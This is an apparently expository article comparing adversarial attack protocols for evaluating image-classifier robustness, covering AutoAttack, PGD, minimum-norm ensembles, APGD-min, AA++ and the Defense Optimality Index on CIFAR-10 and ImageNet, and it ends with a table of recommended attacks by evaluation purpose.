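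Automatic checks aren't yet good enough to replace people. GPT-4 recognised far fewer of the attacked CIFAR-10 images than the three human raters did. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether people can tell that attacked images were modified, compared human ratings with standard measures of image quality. Even the measure that tended to match the ratings best rarely had a correlation with them above 0.3, and for three of the attacks the correlation was close to zero. Those attacks had no norm limit, and an image can look modified and still show its original class, so testing whether attacked images keep their class would need separate human ratings.

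## Which attack should be used for which evaluation?

For a classifier without a detector, AutoAttack is still the best standard test of accuracy within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Minimum-norm attacks are better for finding the nearest misclassified input and for comparing models over a range of budgets. Evaluating a detector requires several attacks, including one that takes the detector into account. Researchers aware of the detectability criticism have responded in opposite ways, and their results help show which remedy works.

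### Keeping AutoAttack

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, mention the argument that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, but use AutoAttack anyway because RobustBench is widely recognised, challenging and often updated. This appeals to convention and doesn't answer the critics, but AutoAttack did suit their claim that adversarial training works better with squared error than with the usual loss. On a WideResNet-70-16, the change raised clean accuracy from 86.94% to 88.57% and robust accuracy from 63.58% to 63.74%. They didn't use a detector, so it didn't matter how easy the perturbations were to detect.

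One paper used a weaker attack for its less important evaluations. To choose among eight loss functions, it tested small networks with ten steps of PGD and ran AutoAttack only on the more promising ones. Under PGD, the network trained with the usual loss had an accuracy of 53.02%, and the one trained with squared error had 54.01%. The same two methods averaged 48.39% and 49.41% under AutoAttack. PGD overstated both scores by more than 4 points but gave nearly the same difference between them. These networks differed only in a few details of training, and a weaker attack is less reliable for comparing models that have less in common.

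Pang and colleagues also ran PGD at budgets from 0 to 255/255 and checked that accuracy fell to zero. At 255/255 an attack can replace the whole image, so a network that still classified images correctly would probably have misleading gradients. A curve of accuracy against budget can therefore show whether an attack has failed, as well as how robust a model is.

### Switching to weaker attacks

*Beyond Accuracy* compares 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, such as accuracy, calibration and robustness. To measure adversarial robustness, the researchers attack each network with FGSM and with ten steps of PGD, both at 8/255. They divide the accuracy under each attack by the clean accuracy and take the geometric mean of the two results. A network that keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD scores √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2.

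They give two reasons for avoiding AutoAttack. The first is the critics' argument about detectability and image size, which also applies to FGSM and PGD. The second is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all the networks without adversarial training below 0.1, which made them hard to distinguish. This is a real problem for a study that consists mostly of such networks.

The researchers also scored the networks with AutoAttack for comparison. The table gives the averages for some of the groups, with group sizes in brackets. Each pair of rows covers matching designs.

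| Networks | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (11) | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial training (11) | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training (19) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A newer recipe with 600 passes through the data (19) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary training (25) | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Self-supervised training, then fine-tuning (25) | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The two protocols appear to use different perturbation budgets. Adversarially trained networks score higher under AutoAttack than under FGSM and PGD, which would be very surprising at the same budget. AutoAttack's budget was probably 4/255, the usual value in RobustBench. Multiplying the AutoAttack scores by clean accuracy gives robust accuracies of 48% to 55% for three networks by Singh and others, close to the 51% to 54% that Scionis and colleagues found at 4/255 for three ImageNet networks by Singh.

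If so, the 600-pass networks show the problem with using a weaker attack. AutoAttack left them about 5% of their correct answers at 4/255. Every perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so they can't keep more than about 5% at the larger budget. Yet FGSM and PGD gave them a score of 0.47, almost that of the adversarially trained networks. FGSM should leave a network with no more correct answers than it had before the attack, so PGD must have left at least 0.47², or 22%. PGD therefore missed many errors that AutoAttack found with half the budget.

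The self-supervised networks are harder to judge. They had a statistically significant advantage under FGSM and PGD, but not under AutoAttack. Fooling them may take slightly larger perturbations, a difference AutoAttack can't show when its perturbation budget is large enough for almost every attack to succeed. Or FGSM and PGD may more often miss perturbations that would fool these networks.

Most of the study's general conclusions hold under both attack protocols, but the rank correlation between the two robustness scores is only 0.64. The choice of protocol also affects the overall ranking, which measures each quality in standard deviations from the mean. Under AutoAttack, the mean robustness score is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so a network that scores 0.68 is 21 standard deviations above the mean. Under FGSM and PGD, a network that scores 0.52 is only 3 standard deviations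 above it. With AutoAttack, robustness therefore outweighs the other eight qualities, and the top five networks are all adversarially trained.

The researchers take this as a sign that AutoAttack doesn't suit their benchmark, though they note that different weights would fix the problem. The problem comes from dividing by a standard deviation that is tiny because nearly every network scores close to zero.

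### Would a smaller budget be enough?

If AutoAttack's perturbations are too strong, reducing the perturbation budget is better than using a weaker attack, because AutoAttack still finds most of the errors within the smaller budget. But no single budget suits both undefended and adversarially trained networks. In the critics' tests, AutoAttack at 0.5/255 succeeded against undefended ImageNet networks on 93% to 98% of images. Telling such networks apart would require an even smaller budget, at which adversarially trained networks would lose hardly any accuracy. Comparing both kinds requires results at several budgets, or the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example.

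Comparing networks at a single perturbation budget can mislead, even when all of them are adversarially trained. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ2, one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations and the other against ℓ∞ only. At the usual budget of 0.5, the first has 58.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and the second has 71.1%. At large enough budgets, the first does better. The choice between them therefore depends on which perturbation size matters.

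They also recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places, and in ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places.

Some of these moves mean little, because many networks have nearly the same score. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 networks score between 64.2% and 65.8%, a difference of 16 images out of the 1,000 tested.

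### How the minimum-norm ensembles work

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed replacing AutoAttack's fixed ensemble with sets of minimum-norm attacks. Their pool contains seven attacks, including FMN and DDN, though not every attack supports every norm. Each attack allows one ordinary run and nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Most also allow five more runs from random starting points. A run lasts up to 500 steps and uses up to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

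One of the seven is new. APGD-min turns APGD into a minimum-norm attack by changing the budget as it goes.

1. It estimates the distance to the decision boundary from the gradient and uses this as its first budget.
2. After a step that fools the network, it shrinks the budget towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far.
3. After a step that fails, it expands the budget.
4. At checkpoints it halves the step size and resumes from the best adversarial example.

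AttackBench had to run APGD about ten times per image to find a small perturbation budget at which the attack succeeded, while APGD-min searches for one in a single run.

Running the whole pool would be slow, so a greedy algorithm sets the number of queries for each run. Every run starts at zero queries, and increases come in steps of 100. For each allowed increase, the algorithm calculates how much closer the ensemble's curves would come to those of the complete pool, using AttackBench's optimality measure averaged over 17 networks. It then applies the increase with the largest gain per added query and repeats.

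Suppose 200 more queries for one attack would raise average optimality by 0.6 points, and 500 more for another would raise it by 1.0. The first gains 0.3 points per 100 queries and the second 0.2, so the algorithm picks the first. It then recalculates the second attack's gain, which may have shrunk because both attacks find small perturbations on the same images. This procedure doesn't guarantee the best possible ensemble, but trying every combination would take far too long.

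Each norm has three ensembles, which use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can stop early or continue. In the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, APGD-min gets 7,500 of the 12,000 queries. The proposed replacement for AutoAttack therefore relies mostly on a modified version of AutoAttack's main attack, APGD, which supports the view that APGD itself isn't what makes the perturbations large.

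### How they compare with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 adversarially trained networks they had kept out of the greedy search, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. The table gives the number of networks on which the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

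| Norm | Whole curve, 4,000 queries | Whole curve, 12,000 queries | Usual budget only, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The ensemble's gain over AutoAttack is largest in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified at a perturbation budget of 3, and the ensemble with 12,000 queries left 15.5%. But on the eight CIFAR-10 networks, the two differed by at most 1.5 percentage points at a budget of 0.5.

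In ℓ∞, AutoAttack and the ensembles perform almost equally. AutoAttack's optimality was between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 networks, so the differences are small enough that interpolating between its ten points could affect some of the comparisons. At the budgets RobustBench uses, AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. The ensembles were at a disadvantage there because the greedy search optimised them for whole curves, but these results give no reason to drop AutoAttack for the leaderboard's main test.

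The new ensembles also lack an attack that works without gradients. Scionis and colleagues say the ensembles can't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients. AutoAttack includes the Square attack for such cases, so a tester who uses the ensembles should run Square as well.

Scionis and colleagues didn't test any detectors either. Their results show that the ensembles find small perturbations, which the critics' image-only detector would probably miss on undefended networks. Nobody has shown that it would also miss them on adversarially trained networks, where even the smallest successful perturbations are much larger.

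### Ranking models without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues summarise each model's robustness curve with the Defense Optimality Index (DOI), which is the area under that curve divided by the area under the curve of an ideal model, the "defense frontier". They construct the frontier by taking the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved on each image.

The area under such a curve equals the average distance to the nearest known error, if images that the model misclassifies before any attack count as zero. Suppose two models have these distances on four images, in colour steps.

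| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average | DOI | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 54% | 75% |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 81% | 50% |
| Frontier | 10 | 10 | 20 | 19 | 14.75 | 100% | 100% |

Model A is better at the usual budget, but model B has the higher DOI because two of its images withstand very large changes.

The DOI divides every model's average distance by the same number, so it ranks models in the same order as their average distances. Adding a new model can change all the scores but can't reverse the order of two existing models. Reporting the average distance would give the same ranking without a reference pool.

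The two CIFAR-10 networks whose curves cross are 12 points apart at the usual budget but nearly tied over the whole curve, with a DOI of 60.4% for the one trained against three norms and 59.5% for the other. In ℓ∞, the ImageNet network with the highest accuracy at 4/255 ranks only fourth by DOI. Scionis and colleagues mention only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the usual budget, but these figures suggest there are more.

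The DOI replaces the choice of a single budget with the choice to weight all budgets equally. An image that withstands a change of 32 colour steps therefore counts as much as four that withstand 8. Yet Bartoldson and colleagues found that even at 8/255, AutoAttack made about 7% of CIFAR-10 images hard for people to recognise. At much larger budgets, keeping the original label may no longer be correct. Someone who cares about small perturbations should compare the curves only over that range.

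The norm also matters, because a network's ranking in one norm is a poor guide to its ranking in others. One CIFAR-10 network ranks first by DOI in ℓ∞, the norm it was trained for, but in the bottom half in ℓ0 (which counts how many values change), ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Curves can also save computation. More queries can only lower a model's measured robustness, so if a new model's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, further testing can't put the new model ahead. The tester can then stop. If the curves are close, the tester continues with the larger ensembles.

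### AA++

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues changed AutoAttack less. They made AA++ by adding SuperDeepFool to the ensemble, where it replaced targeted APGD in the version they tested. They report that AA++ is significantly faster.

The query counts of Scionis and colleagues suggest that a saving can come from the images AutoAttack fails to break. In ℓ2, AutoAttack used an average of 195 queries per image on a network with a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and 7,566 on one with 77.1%. It therefore uses about 200 queries on an image that its first attack breaks and about 9,800 on one that all four attacks fail to break. On the second network, about 99% of the queries went to images it failed to break.

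An additional attack can't reduce the computation for surviving images, because they have to go through every attack. On a very robust network, most of the reduction must therefore come from removing an attack. Targeted APGD computes 900 gradients for each surviving image, 100 for each of nine target classes. APGD with cross-entropy computes 100, and FAB probably about 900. Removing targeted APGD would then eliminate nearly half of the gradient computations. SuperDeepFool would add some, but it needed only 25 per image on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. Total running time would fall by a smaller proportion, because Square's 5,000 forward passes would remain.

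Replacing targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool has a risk. Targeted APGD did well against the k-winners-take-all defense, where DeepFool almost completely failed, and SuperDeepFool may share DeepFool's weakness. A tester who suspects misleading gradients should use both targeted APGD and SuperDeepFool.

AA++ doesn't answer the detectability criticism either, because APGD with cross-entropy still supplies many of its perturbations at close to full size.

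### Recommendations by purpose

The table matches five purposes with suitable attacks. The first row applies only to models that meet RobustBench's three conditions. A defence that doesn't meet them needs an adaptive attack, whatever the purpose. Weaker attacks such as PGD are fine for quick checks during development, as long as a stronger attack confirms the final result.

The distances in the second row describe a model more than the threat from an attacker. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that ℓ2 perturbations may not be realistic for images, but value them for what they show about a classifier's geometry.

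A detector test should include perturbations of several sizes, because some detectors catch small ones more easily. APGD-min would reduce the computation needed for such a test. For a deployed system, the limits on the attack depend on the attacker's access and aims.

| Purpose | Attack | Budget | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case accuracy at a budget | AutoAttack, with a minimum-norm ensemble added in ℓ2 | One stated budget, such as 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-10 or 4/255 for ImageNet | Clean accuracy, and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack achieves |
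| Distance to the nearest error | SuperDeepFool, FMN or DDN in ℓ2; APGD-min, or APGD with a search over budgets, in ℓ∞ | None in advance, since the attack finds a distance for each image | Median distance, the share of images with no error found, and success after rounding to 8 bits |
| Comparison of models | A minimum-norm ensemble plus Square, with the same images and number of queries for every model | A range that includes the usual budget | Robustness curves, where they cross, and average distance as a summary |
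| Test of a detector | Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, plus one adapted to the detector | Several sizes up to one stated limit | Robust accuracy with rejection, at a fixed false-alarm rate such as 1% or 5%, and the miss rate for each attack |
| Risk to a deployed system | Attacks that a plausible attacker could carry out, plus an adaptive attack as the worst case | Whatever change the attacker could get away with, which may exceed any norm limit | Who the attacker is, what they know, how often they achieve their aim against the whole system, and what it costs them |
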